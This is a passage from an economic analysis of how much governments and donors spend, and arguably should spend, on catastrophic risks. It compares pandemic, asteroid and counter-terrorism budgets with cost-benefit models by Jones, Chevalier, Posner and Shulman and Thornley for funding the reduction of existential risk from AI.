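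The narrow figure is also flawed, because it consists mainly of spending to keep weapons away from terrorists and new nuclear states, although a war between the existing nuclear powers would kill far more people.

One way to deal with incidental help is to subtract what the buyer would have spent if the catastrophic risk did not exist. Suppose a power company builds a solar farm for $100 million when a gas plant with the same output would have cost $90 million. The IEA would count $100 million of clean investment, but the company paid only $10 million extra to avoid the emissions. If the solar farm were cheaper than the gas plant, the company would have paid nothing extra. The full $100 million is better for tracking how quickly the world is replacing fossil fuels, while the $10 million is better for comparison with willingness to pay, because it measures what people have given up to reduce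 the risk.

### Plans, promises and emergency money

A published budget may show what an agency needs, what it requested, what a legislature approved or what the agency spent. ASPR's report contains several of these. Congress approved $6.7 billion for countermeasures in fiscal 2025, and the president requested about the same for 2026. The agencies estimate, without considering the government's other priorities, that they will need $20.3 billion for 2027, three times as much. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* describes the report as proposing $53.5 billion for 2027–2029, compared with $20 billion if funding stays flat. The larger figure isn't a formal request, and ASPR warns that its estimates don't replace the president's budget.

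A single report can also give different figures for how much funding is needed. The G20 panel's figure of $15 billion a year comes from its 2021 report, but REPPARE's *Closing the Deal?* (2026), a critique from the University of Leeds, cites the same report for at least $34 billion a year in additional public funding.

In philanthropy, the largest gap is between wealth and donations. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, an online model of future giving, estimates that about $311 billion could eventually be available from the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. But the donors must turn shares into cash, decide how fast to give it away and choose between causes. Allowing for this, the model forecasts $6.84 billion a year for AI safety in the strict sense, which is about 2% of the wealth and 12 times what the bulletin's funders gave in 2025.

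Emergency funding can make a single year's spending figure misleading. World spending on pandemic preparedness rose from $113 billion in 2016 to $267 billion in 2021, and the G20 panel attributes the high figures for 2021 and 2022 to Covid-19. ASPR's figures leave out emergency funds, which keeps the years comparable but omits much of what the government spends when a pandemic arrives.

Defence budgets have the same problem. The US total of $1.05 trillion for 2026 includes $156 billion from a single act that Congress passed in 2025, without which the total is $893 billion. The choice of total affects pandemic spending targets, because the G20 panel wants richer countries to spend 0.5–1% of their defence budgets on biological security. For the United States, that would be $5.3–10.5 billion with the act's money included and $4.5–8.9 billion without it.

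A one-off purchase can also create a yearly bill. The national stockpile spent nothing on the anthrax drug Anthim in 2025, but ASPR estimates that the stockpile will need $112.5 million a year from 2027 to replace expiring stock that the government bought earlier.

### Costs that never appear in a budget

A regulation can reduce a risk while costing the government little, because firms and households pay for it. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in *The Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act from 1990 to 2020* (2011) that complying with the 1990 amendments to the act would cost about $65 billion a year by 2020. The agency's budget in 2020 was about $9 billion. A count of public spending would therefore miss most of what Americans paid for cleaner air.

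The same could happen with catastrophic risks. Suppose a law requires AI developers to test each new model for two months before releasing it. The regulator costs $10 million a year, the tests cost the companies $200 million, and the delays cost them $1 billion in lost profits. The programme costs $10 million if only public spending is counted, $210 million if the tests are included and $1.21 billion if the delays are too. The last figure probably overstates the cost to society, since some of the lost profits go to competitors whose models are already on sale.

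A tax on AI chips, like the one Jones suggests, moves money from developers to the government without using it up. If the government spends the revenue on safety research, the research is the cost, and adding the tax to it would count the same money twice. The tax may have a further cost if it discourages useful work, but that cost will not usually equal the revenue.

The Covid-19 benchmark includes these hidden costs, because the 4% of GDP that Jones uses is lost output. Most of that loss fell on businesses and workers, not on a health agency's budget. Comparing it with AI safety grants therefore sets the full cost of one response against part of the cost of another. The mismatch hardly matters here, since 4% of American GDP is more than $1 trillion, far more than even several billion dollars of hidden spending by AI companies. It would matter a great deal for a smaller benchmark, such as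 the cost of running a nuclear safety inspectorate.

### American pandemic spending, counted three ways

The G20 panel recommends that every country spend at least 0.1–0.2% of its GDP on pandemic preparedness each year. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so the benchmark comes to $85–170 per person. The table compares three counts of American spending with the $85 minimum, assuming a population of 340 million.

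| What the count includes | Total | Per person | Share of the $85 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the budget lines that ASPR's report labels pandemic influenza (fiscal 2025) | $0.68 billion | $2.00 | 2% |
| All the medical countermeasures in ASPR's report (fiscal 2025) | $6.7 billion | $19.70 | 23% |
| The OECD's broad count (2023) | About $95 billion | $279 | 328% |

Under the same benchmark, the United States would have to quadruple its spending to reach the recommended minimum if it now spends $6.7 billion, but could cut spending by 39% and still be at the top of the recommended range if the OECD's figure is right.

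The OECD's figure is the fairer comparison because the panel based its benchmark on the same kind of broad count. The $6.7 billion leaves out disease surveillance that any pandemic plan would need, as well as the military's programmes. It also includes spending that has little to do with pandemics, such as $51 million for nerve-agent antidotes. The influenza lines are even narrower, since they exclude coronaviruses and any research that could help against many diseases.

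But the benchmark also requires little when spending is counted broadly. The world spent just over $100 billion a year from 2016 to 2020, close to the bottom of the recommended range, and the panel says this left the world largely unprepared for Covid-19. In 2022 the world spent $230 billion, slightly more than the $220 billion at the top of the range. The panel responds that the 2022 figure was temporary and that foreign aid has since fallen. That is a good reason to worry about future spending, but it doesn't explain why 0.1% would be enough.

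The benchmark is even less useful for poor countries. In a country with a GDP of $1,000 per person, 0.1–0.2% of GDP is $1–2 per person. The OECD estimates that low-income countries already spent $3.70 per person in 2022, more than 60% of it from abroad. If that aid stopped, a poor country could meet the target from its own taxes and still have less to spend than before.

Under the narrow count, US spending would miss the target even if Congress funded everything on the agencies' list. The agencies say they need $20.3 billion in 2027, which is about $60 per person, $25 below the minimum.

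## What can spending on one risk tell us about another?

A town that spends $2 million a year on flood defences might conclude that it should spend at least as much on preventing wildfires, which kill as many of its residents. Economists and campaigners reason the same way about catastrophes. Society paid a certain sum to deal with one risk, another risk is at least as bad, so the other risk deserves at least the same sum. In the town's case, this works only if all of the following are true:

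- Floods and fires are about equally likely.
- A fire would do about as much harm as a flood.
- A dollar spent on clearing brush removes as much risk as a dollar spent on flood walls.
- The town's own residents get the benefit in both cases, so the town isn't paying to protect the next valley.
- The $2 million was a sensible amount to spend on floods.

Arithmetic can correct for differences in probability and harm. If fires are half as likely as floods, the town can halve the figure. It is harder to check whether the original budget was sensible, especially for catastrophes. American agencies rely heavily on cost-benefit analysis for car safety and air quality, but *Catastrophic Risk Review* (Livermore, 2022) finds that they have mostly managed catastrophic risks without it. It attributes this more to procedure than to method. Many budgets that could serve as reference points have therefore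 never undergone a cost-benefit analysis.

### The Covid-19 benchmark

Jones uses Covid-19 as a benchmark, with spending of 4% of GDP against a 0.3% mortality risk. If people pay in proportion to the risk, removing a 1% mortality risk from AI would justify spending about 13% of a year's GDP (4% ÷ 0.3), either all at once or as 1.3% a year for ten years. For 340 million people with a GDP of $85,000 each, the total is $3.9 trillion, or about $11,300 per person. Jones's other method, which values each life at $10 million, gives $100,000 per person for the same risk, about nine times as much.

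Jones doubts that 4% was the right amount, and his earlier work suggests it was too low. With Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he assumed a mortality rate of 0.44% and found that society would be willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic. That scales to 64% of GDP for a 1% risk, nearly five times the figure based on actual losses.

The 0.3% is also an awkward divisor, because those deaths happened despite the precautions. Americans' 4% bought the difference between the actual death toll and the higher one they would have suffered without precautions, and nobody observed that higher toll. If it would have been 0.8% of the population, the 4% bought a cut of 0.5 percentage points, and removing a 1% risk would be worth 8% of GDP instead of 13%.

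### What the United States pays to stop asteroids

In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk from AI. But she doubts that Covid-19 or ordinary safety rules show how much people will pay to avoid extinction, because the people who take precautions in those cases also get much of the benefit. Someone who stays at home during a pandemic lowers their own risk, and a government that funds a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first. A country that makes AI safer protects everyone else too. Chevalier thinks asteroid defence is a closer match, because a large asteroid could kill everyone and the country that deflects it cannot keep the benefit for itself.

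In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or wider by 2020, but at first provided little money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, and in 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid big enough to destroy a city. Chevalier estimates that the United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025. She rounds the total up generously to $3 billion, then calculates the value of a life implied by that spending.

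1. An asteroid that could cause civilization to collapse hits the Earth about once in 700,000 years, and one that could cause mass casualties locally about once in 20,000 years. The United States covers 2% of the Earth's surface, so she counts 2% of the smaller strikes. The annual risk is 1/700,000 + 2% × 1/20,000, or 2.4 in a million.
2. She guesses that NASA's work has halved this risk, a cut of 1.2 in a million per year, or 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years.
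3. For 340 million Americans, this prevents about 4,100 expected deaths.
4. Dividing $3 billion by 4,100 gives roughly $0.75 million per life.

Jones's corresponding figure is $7.5 million, ten times as much. (He reduces the usual $10 million because people will have fewer years left to live when the danger arrives a decade from now.)

Chevalier presents her result as a rough calculation, and different inputs could change it substantially. She treats a strike by a city-killer as if it would kill every American. Excluding those strikes reduces the expected deaths prevented to about 2,400 and raises the value of a life to $1.2 million. But she counts only ten years of benefits, although she assumes the risk has halved permanently. Over fifty years, her original figures would imply only $0.15 million per life, before the cost of continued monitoring.

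A low average cost per life saved also doesn't prove that a government would refuse to pay more. Chevalier deals with this by assuming constant returns, meaning that the next $3 billion would buy as much safety as the last. If it bought only a tenth as much, each further life saved would cost more than $7 million, and a government that stopped spending at $3 billion could value lives almost as highly as Jones does. Chevalier accepts that weaker returns would raise her figure, but she thinks American spending is probably still low.

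Asteroid budgets also depend on project schedules. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) lists $296.7 million for planetary defence in fiscal 2024, of which $255.7 million was for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for dangerous asteroids. It projects $346.3 million for planetary defence in 2027 and $81 million in 2028, as spending on the telescope falls. An anchor based on the 2027 figure would be more than four times as large as one based on the 2028 figure, though the danger from asteroids would be the same in both years.

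Congress has also departed from the plan. It gave the telescope $300 million for 2026, more than the $266.3 million the White House had requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. For 2027, AGU (2026), an association of Earth and space scientists, reports a committee figure of $283.7 million, less than the $305.5 million NASA had projected.

### Why the figure is so low

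Chevalier considers several explanations for the low spending, and each has different implications for an AI budget.

One explanation is that the public has trouble with small probabilities. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, and 60% put it at the top of the agency's priorities. People can favour a programme without knowing whether $300 million a year is too much or too little. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts Richard Posner's similar explanation for the neglect of catastrophes. Films have made these disasters easy to picture, but people struggle to take their probabilities seriously when there is no historical record. Chevalier expects the problem to be worse for AI, because the probability of an AI catastrophe is subjective. If she is right, the $0.75 million reflects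 a mistake, and a planner should adjust it upwards.

People may also not regard extinction as the sum of everyone's individual deaths. Chevalier notes that some philosophers doubt extinction is bad at all. Others believe it is worse than the sum because it would also prevent future generations from existing. If the public cares less about extinction than the sum implies, the low figure reflects a real preference, and standard values of life would overstate what people want to spend. Asteroid spending can't show which view the public holds, since low spending could come from indifference or confusion.

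Chevalier also considers free riding, which means benefiting from protection that someone else pays for. Denmark has about 6 million people. A programme that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million prevents six expected Danish deaths, a benefit worth $60 million at $10 million a life. Denmark gets this benefit whether or not it contributes, so it has a reason to let others pay. If every country reasons this way, the programme gets too little money or none.

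Chevalier estimates that Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, and that other countries contribute almost nothing. European incomes and values of life are also about half the American level, so she finds that Europe and the United States underspend by a similar proportion.

Free riding is a poor explanation for the American figure. Chevalier's calculation counts only American lives, valued at $7.5 million each, and the total is still ten times what the United States spent. The United States also couldn't leave the work to others, because hardly anyone else was doing it.

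Free riding could be a bigger problem for AI than for asteroid defence, because countries can profit from AI but not from an asteroid. If the United States restricts its AI companies, other countries may move faster, which would cancel some of the risk reduction that Americans paid for. Chevalier finds some encouragement in asteroid defence, where the European Space Agency paid for Hera, a mission to study the results of DART, and NASA appointed American scientists to take part.

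### The same risk at two prices

Suppose a programme would lower the chance of human extinction from AI by half a percentage point over ten years. Among 340 million Americans, that would prevent 1.7 million expected deaths. At Chevalier's $0.75 million per life, the programme would be worth about $1.3 trillion, or $128 billion a year. At $7.5 million per life, it would be worth $12.8 trillion, or more than 4% of American GDP each year.

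Even the lower figure is more than 200 times the $0.55 billion that the main donors gave to AI safety in 2025. Government spending is even smaller. *Congress saves NASA science missions FY2026*, an article on the grant-tracking website Granted AI, reports that Congress directed $55 million to AI standards and safety research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology for 2026, less than a fifth of what it gave NASA's asteroid telescope.

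Chevalier's reply therefore challenges Jones's largest figures much more than it challenges his claim that society spends too little. But the $1.3 trillion is only an upper limit on what the government should pay for the half-point cut. If researchers could achieve the cut for $20 billion, the government should pay that amount.

### Posner's inverse cost-benefit analysis

Chevalier works out the value of a life from a budget and a probability. Posner had earlier used a budget and a value of life to work out a probability, a method he calls inverse cost-benefit analysis.

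Ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires a probability. For tsunamis, Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, supposes that a disaster like the one in the Indian Ocean strikes once a century, but many catastrophes have no record to go by. His inverse method gets around this by asking what probability would match current spending:

implied annual probability = annual spending ÷ loss if the disaster happens

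Posner concludes that the government should spend more if the best estimate of the true probability is much higher than the implied one. The table shows his results for three of the four risks he studied, alongside the estimates of the true probability that Parson (2007) compares them with in *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book.

| Disaster | Annual spending | Loss | Implied annual probability | Estimated annual probability |
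|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-kilometre asteroid that kills everyone | $4 million | $600 trillion | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 50–100 million |
| 2-kilometre asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people | $4 million | $3,000 trillion | 1 in 750 million | 1 in 250,000 |
| Biological attack that kills 100 million Americans | $2 billion | $1,000 trillion | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 (Parson's guess) |
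| Abrupt climate change that permanently costs 20% of American GDP | $1.7 billion | $67 trillion | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 100,000 to a few in 10,000 |

The fourth risk was a particle accelerator accident that destroys the Earth. Parson thinks the method isn't much use here, because published upper limits on the probability range from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion a year, and the only obvious precaution is to restrict the research.

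The results depend on the value of life that Posner assumes. He uses only $50,000 per life in the first row, where spending looks about right, and $2 million in the second. Applying $2 million to the first row would raise the loss to $24,000 trillion and lower the implied probability to 1 in 6 billion, so spending on the larger asteroid would also look far too low. We cannot infer both the probability and the value of life from a budget, so Posner has to assume the value of life and Chevalier the probability.

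The choice of what to count as spending matters just as much. Parson points out that Posner's climate figure covers scientific research but omits about $3 billion a year for energy technology. Including that money, and placing the disaster a few decades in the future, raises the implied probability to about 1 in 10,000. This is within the range of expert estimates, so spending no longer looks clearly too low. Parson also found that the book mistakenly gives the climate probability as 1 in 388,000, which is ten times too small. Posner repeated the wrong figure in a talk, according to Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*.

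The *Reason* article makes a similar objection to the figure for biological attacks. It argues for including spending on intelligence, military operations and medical research, and gives a rough guess of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 for the resulting implied probability. If the loss is $1,000 trillion, as Posner assumes, those probabilities would imply spending of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, which seems far too much to attribute to preventing biological attacks.

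Parson's main objection is that Posner compares total spending with the total expected loss, when the right budget depends on what additional spending achieves. Suppose that the probability P falls as spending E rises, according to

P = k × E<sup>−a</sup>

where k is a constant and a is the percentage by which the probability falls when spending rises by 1%. If L is the loss from the disaster, the best budget makes the sum of spending and expected loss, E + P × L, as small as possible. This happens when

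E = a × P × L

The best budget is a times the expected loss, but Posner's rule leaves out a, so it is right only if a equals 1. For a biological attack with a remaining probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected loss is $100 billion a year. Posner says the government was spending $2 billion. The right budget is $10 billion if a is 0.1, and $1 billion if a is 0.01. Parson still tolerates the method as a rough guide where the numbers are very far apart, as they are for the 2-kilometre asteroid.

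Economists have also drawn opposite conclusions from the low asteroid budget. Martin Weitzman argued that societies might pay almost unlimited sums to avoid the end of civilization. William Nordhaus calculated that Weitzman's theory implies the world would pay $10 trillion to remove a 1-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike, and he objects that people don't pay such sums. Bailey, who describes the dispute in *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk*, gives the roughly $4 million a year spent on asteroids as an example. Posner treats the $4 million as evidence of neglect, while Nordhaus's reasoning implies that it is evidence of what people want. The second reading would be more convincing if officials had weighed the risk carefully when setting the budget, but Livermore's findings suggest that they usually don't.

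### Terrorists, seat belts and weedkillers

American spending on counter-terrorism would give a very different anchor. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, estimate that the United States was spending $75 billion a year more on domestic counter-terrorism than before September 11, 2001. They calculate that, to pay for itself, the extra money would have to prevent 150 attacks a year like the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which cost about $500 million, or 15 a year like the 2005 London bombings, which cost up to $5 billion. In the twelve years after September 11, Islamist terrorists killed 19 people in the United States. Mueller and Stewart conclude that the increase was probably too large.

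Their conclusion depends on how likely the worst attacks are. They put the damage from a nuclear bomb in central New York at $5 trillion, so the extra $75 billion a year would pay for itself by preventing one such attack every 67 years. They consider a nuclear attack very unlikely, but a reader who disagreed could use their method to defend all of that spending. They are more favourable to the FBI's $3 billion counter-terrorism budget, which would break even by preventing one attack on the scale of September 11 every 60 years.

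Mueller and Stewart's figures also imply a price per life. In *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (2014), they put total spending on domestic counter-terrorism at about $100 billion a year. If that spending prevents one attack like September 11 every decade, it saves about 300 lives and $18 billion in other losses a year. The remaining $82 billion comes to about $275 million per life saved, more than 350 times Chevalier's figure for asteroids.

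The same paper lists the cost per life saved of dozens of American safety rules. Seat belts and air bags cost $140,000 per life, while a limit on two weedkillers in drinking water cost $156 billion, more than a million times as much. Mueller and Stewart cite a finding by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell that regulators are generally unwilling to spend more than $1 million per life and very reluctant to spend more than $10 million. This is a tendency at best, because the list includes a dozen or so rules that cost more than $10 million per life.

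In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, Tengs, Adams and colleagues (1995) found a similar spread in a larger collection of published estimates, covering 587 ways of preventing early deaths. They revised the estimates where possible to make them comparable. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion for each year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical treatment, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. These figures measure what each intervention costs for the benefit it provides, so a low figure doesn't show that society places a low value on life. But a government that wanted to save as many years of life as possible would not pay $2.8 million for one year while it could still buy others for $19,000.

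The next table shows what the same half-percentage-point cut in the risk of an AI disaster would be worth at several of these prices. The Covid-19 price is based on the assumption that giving up 4% of GDP, or $3,400 per person, removed a 0.3% risk of death.

| Reference point | Price per life | Value of preventing 1.7 million expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts and air bags | $0.14 million | $0.24 trillion |
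| Asteroid defence | $0.75 million | $1.3 trillion |
| Covid-19 | $1.1 million | $1.9 trillion |
| Jones's value of life | $7.5 million | $12.8 trillion |
| Counter-terrorism, if it prevents one September 11 a decade | $275 million | $470 trillion |

The counter-terrorism figure is about 16 times American GDP, so no government could pay it even if it wanted to.

### Can a planner correct a bad anchor?

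Supporters of anchors could reply that an inconsistent budget is still worth using once corrected. This is a good reply when the error concerns what the money bought. Adding Parson's $3 billion for energy technology, for example, makes the climate figure more accurate. A planner could also remove the city-killers from Chevalier's calculation, or estimate how many people would have died of Covid-19 without precautions. The corrected figures would still be evidence of what Americans have been willing to pay.

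The reply is much weaker when the error is in the spending decision. Suppose a planner believes that Congress undervalued lives by a factor of ten because voters have trouble with small probabilities. Multiplying the asteroid-based $1.3 trillion by ten gives about $13 trillion, but the planner could have reached the same answer from the $7.5 million value of life without using the asteroid budget. To know that the factor was ten, the planner already needed the value of life that they were trying to infer from that budget.

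Inconsistent budgets can also show where to move money, even if no one has settled the value of a life. Later work by Tengs, published by the American think tank NCPA, found that phosphorus plants spent $2.8 million a year on controlling radioactive emissions. At a cost of $5.4 million per year of life saved, this saved about half a year of life annually. At the median cost in the 1995 study, the same money would have saved 67 years of life.

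This kind of comparison can produce much lower figures than asteroid defence does. A comment on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* points out that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each. For a foundation that valued all of the world's eight billion lives equally, the half-point cut would prevent 40 million expected deaths. If the charities could expand at the same cost per life, the foundation should pay at most $200 billion for the cut, because above that price the charities would save more lives for the same money.

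## How large a budget does cost-benefit analysis support?

A planner can calculate a catastrophe budget, rather than borrow a figure from NATO or NASA, if they know how likely the disaster is, how much people would lose and how far spending would lower the chance. Economists and philosophers have tried to do this, mostly for AI, and their answers run from nothing to more than a fifth of national income.

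### Jones's rule

Jones imagines a typical person who earns an income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk of extinction and consumes the rest, c. Extinction can strike once, at the end of a period of perhaps ten years, and its probability δ falls as x rises. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ) × βV

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, V is the satisfaction from the rest of life if the danger passes, and β discounts the future. An extra dollar for safety costs u′(c), the satisfaction it would have bought in the shops. It gains the resulting fall in δ, multiplied by βV. Spending should rise until the two are equal:

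u′(c) = −δ′ × βV

where δ′ is the change in the probability per extra dollar, a negative number. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing them by c × u′(c) gives a rule for s, the share of income to spend on safety:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The rule has the same form as the corrected version of Posner's method, in which the best budget is an elasticity times the expected loss.

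Jones illustrates the rule with a 1% risk and a $10 million life, which is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. He sets the elasticity at 0.01, so that 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. The rule then gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. Jones regards these inputs as low and concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be worthwhile. He calls the elasticity plausible but has no data for it.

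The 1.8% is a total for the whole period before the danger arrives, not an annual rate. It is a share of one year's income because v counts years of consumption. Spread over ten years, it is 0.18% a year, or about $50 billion a year for the United States.

### The full model

The elasticity is unlikely to stay fixed as spending grows, so Jones's full model uses a curve on which each dollar achieves less than the one before:

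δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ<sub>0</sub> + φδ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−αx</sup>

δ<sub>0</sub> is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α determines how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises. In the baseline case, the danger arrives in ten years, the initial risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Jones uses his reduced value of $7.5 million a life, which is roughly 120 years of consumption after discounting at 1% a year.

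With these inputs, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The middle column of the table shows how the best budget changes when Jones varies one input at a time. The last column corrects a problem, explained below, with how the draft counts costs.

| Case | Jones's draft, % of GDP a year | With ten years of cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0 |
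| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 0 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0 |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0 |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3 | 0 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 4.9 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the inputs at random from ranges such as 0–2% for the initial risk and $5–15 million for the value of a life. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. These figures come from his March 2025 draft. The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), has the same main conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year makes sense in most of the cases he considers.

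The best budget is zero when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones approximates this condition as

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years, and WTP is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, in years of GDP. At baseline the WTP is 0.5% × 120 = 0.6, and the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the left side would be 0.3 and the best budget would be nothing.

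### Ten years of spending at one year's cost

The T in that condition is hard to defend. By Jones's own assumptions, a country that spent a full year's GDP would eliminate half of a risk worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. It would therefore spend a year's GDP to gain 0.3 of one, a loss no matter how many years the spending is spread over. Even the first dollars would buy only about 42 cents of safety each. The condition comes out at 3 because the draft counts the effect of ten years of spending but only one year of the cost.

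The baseline budget has the same problem. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, but the 0.33-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth only 0.33% × 120 = 0.4 years. The 15.8% is also higher than Jones's simpler estimate of willingness to pay, 5–10% of income a year to eliminate a 1% risk entirely, which suggests an error.

Counting all ten years of cost has the same effect on the equation as dividing the risk by ten. The best budget is then zero at baseline and stays there until the initial risk passes about 2.4%. A 5% risk would justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk would justify 15.8%. Jones's large budgets therefore still hold for someone who thinks the danger is ten times what he assumes. Some experts give estimates that high. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%,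 depending on the wording, although that isn't an estimate for the next ten years.

A result from computer security limits the budget without any estimate of how well the money works. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, spending on protection should never exceed about 37% of the expected loss. For a curve like Jones's the proof is short. If the removable loss is L, and spending x reduces it to Le<sup>−ax</sup>, the total of spending and remaining loss is smallest at

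x = ln(aL) ÷ a

As a share of L, the budget is ln(aL) ÷ aL, which is never more than 1/e, or about 0.37. Jones's removable loss is 0.6 years of GDP, so the budget can't exceed 0.22 years of GDP, or 2.2% of GDP a year for ten years. His headline figure of 1% is still possible for a 1% risk, but only if safety spending is much more effective than he assumes.

### Shulman and Thornley's list

Shulman and Thornley begin with the costs of measures a government could fund. Their pandemic measures, based on the Biden administration's request, would cost $176.4 billion over a decade. A Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would check rivers and wastewater across the country for new pathogens, would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run, or $122.4 billion over the decade. They allow up to $10 billion each for reducing the risk of nuclear war and for AI safety and governance, and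 $0.8 billion for the body that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. The total is $319.6 billion, which they present as "less than $400 billion".

For the size of the danger they rely mainly on Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 5% for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics. These imply that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They reach their $646 billion value for a 0.1-point cut in the ten-year chance of a global catastrophe in four steps:

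1. At least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion would die, so each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying.
2. With 330 million Americans, the cut saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

The benefit is 1.6 times the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider this conservative because they chose the least favourable official figures at each step. The $7 million is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and 7% is the highest discount rate in normal federal use. They also assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end. They leave out foreign lives and any disaster that kills fewer than 5 billion people. With their preferred estimate of a 0.5-point cut, the ratio rises above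 5. If they also use the department's main value of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, it rises above 20.

A list of programmes can have a good overall benefit-cost ratio even if one of them is a poor investment. If cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is again valued at $646 billion, the observatory would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.019 points to pay for itself. The AI programme would need to lower it by only 0.0015 points, or about 1 in 65,000. A government that doubted the observatory could drop it, and the remaining items would break even at 0.03 points. The case for spending $10 billion on AI safety is therefore much stronger than the case for spending the full $400 billion.

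Shulman and Thornley also argue that a government can accept their conclusion without giving any weight to future generations. They calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people alive in 2025. Those people's share of the benefit is $517 billion, still more than the cost. For projects that would do little for anyone alive today, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilization, Shulman and Thornley would count what citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. At $5 a year per person, Americans could fund $1.65 billion of such projects annually.

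Jones makes the same claim about future generations, but it fails once his costs are corrected. At his baseline, a selfish planner would spend nothing, while a planner who cared about one future generation the size of the present population would spend 4.9% of GDP a year. Shulman and Thornley can leave out future people because they assume that safety costs much less.

### Nobody has measured what the money buys

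Shulman and Thornley assume that spending reduces risk more than ten times as much as it does on Jones's baseline curve. They conservatively assume that $400 billion, about 1.4% of a year's American GDP, would lower each American's risk of death by 0.055 percentage points. On Jones's curve, the same money would lower it by less than 0.005 points.

If Jones's model uses Shulman and Thornley's assumption about how effective spending is, and counts all ten years of cost, the optimal budget is about 1.9% of GDP a year, or $550 billion. This restores Jones's headline result, but only if the assumption, which was made for $400 billion of projects, also holds for $5.5 trillion. Shulman and Thornley expect returns to fall steeply once governments have funded the best projects, so the optimal budget is probably lower.

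Neither estimate of effectiveness is based on evidence about past projects. To defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to picture a huge number of worlds like ours in 2025, differing only in the things we are unsure about. They claim that their programmes would prevent a catastrophe within the decade in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds, and call this a low bar. It may be, but the exercise only restates their guess in a form that is easier to imagine. Jones handles the uncertainty by simulating a wide range of values, which shows how much the result depends on the guess but doesn't make the guess more accurate.

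More detailed models have the same difficulty. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI laboratory that divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and making its models more capable. In the main scenario, the laboratory moves computing power from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, and customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received over 18 months. The chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was smaller to begin with. These reductions are very large relative to the lost services, but Gan describes the numbers as a scenario built from judgements about risk, not as estimates. The model can help a regulator decide who should give up computing power for safety research, and when, if the research works about as well as the scenario assumes.

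### Do prices for small risks apply to large ones?

Studies of the value of a life cover risks of 1 in 10,000, far smaller than Jones's 1% risk. That is a fair objection to his figure for the whole risk, but it applies less to a programme that removes a small part of the risk. Shulman and Thornley's reduction of 0.055 percentage points over ten years is about half of 1 in 10,000 each year, well within the range that the studies cover.

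Jones's model also accounts for people's limited resources. As the safety budget grows, consumption falls and each remaining dollar becomes more valuable, which limits the size of the budget.

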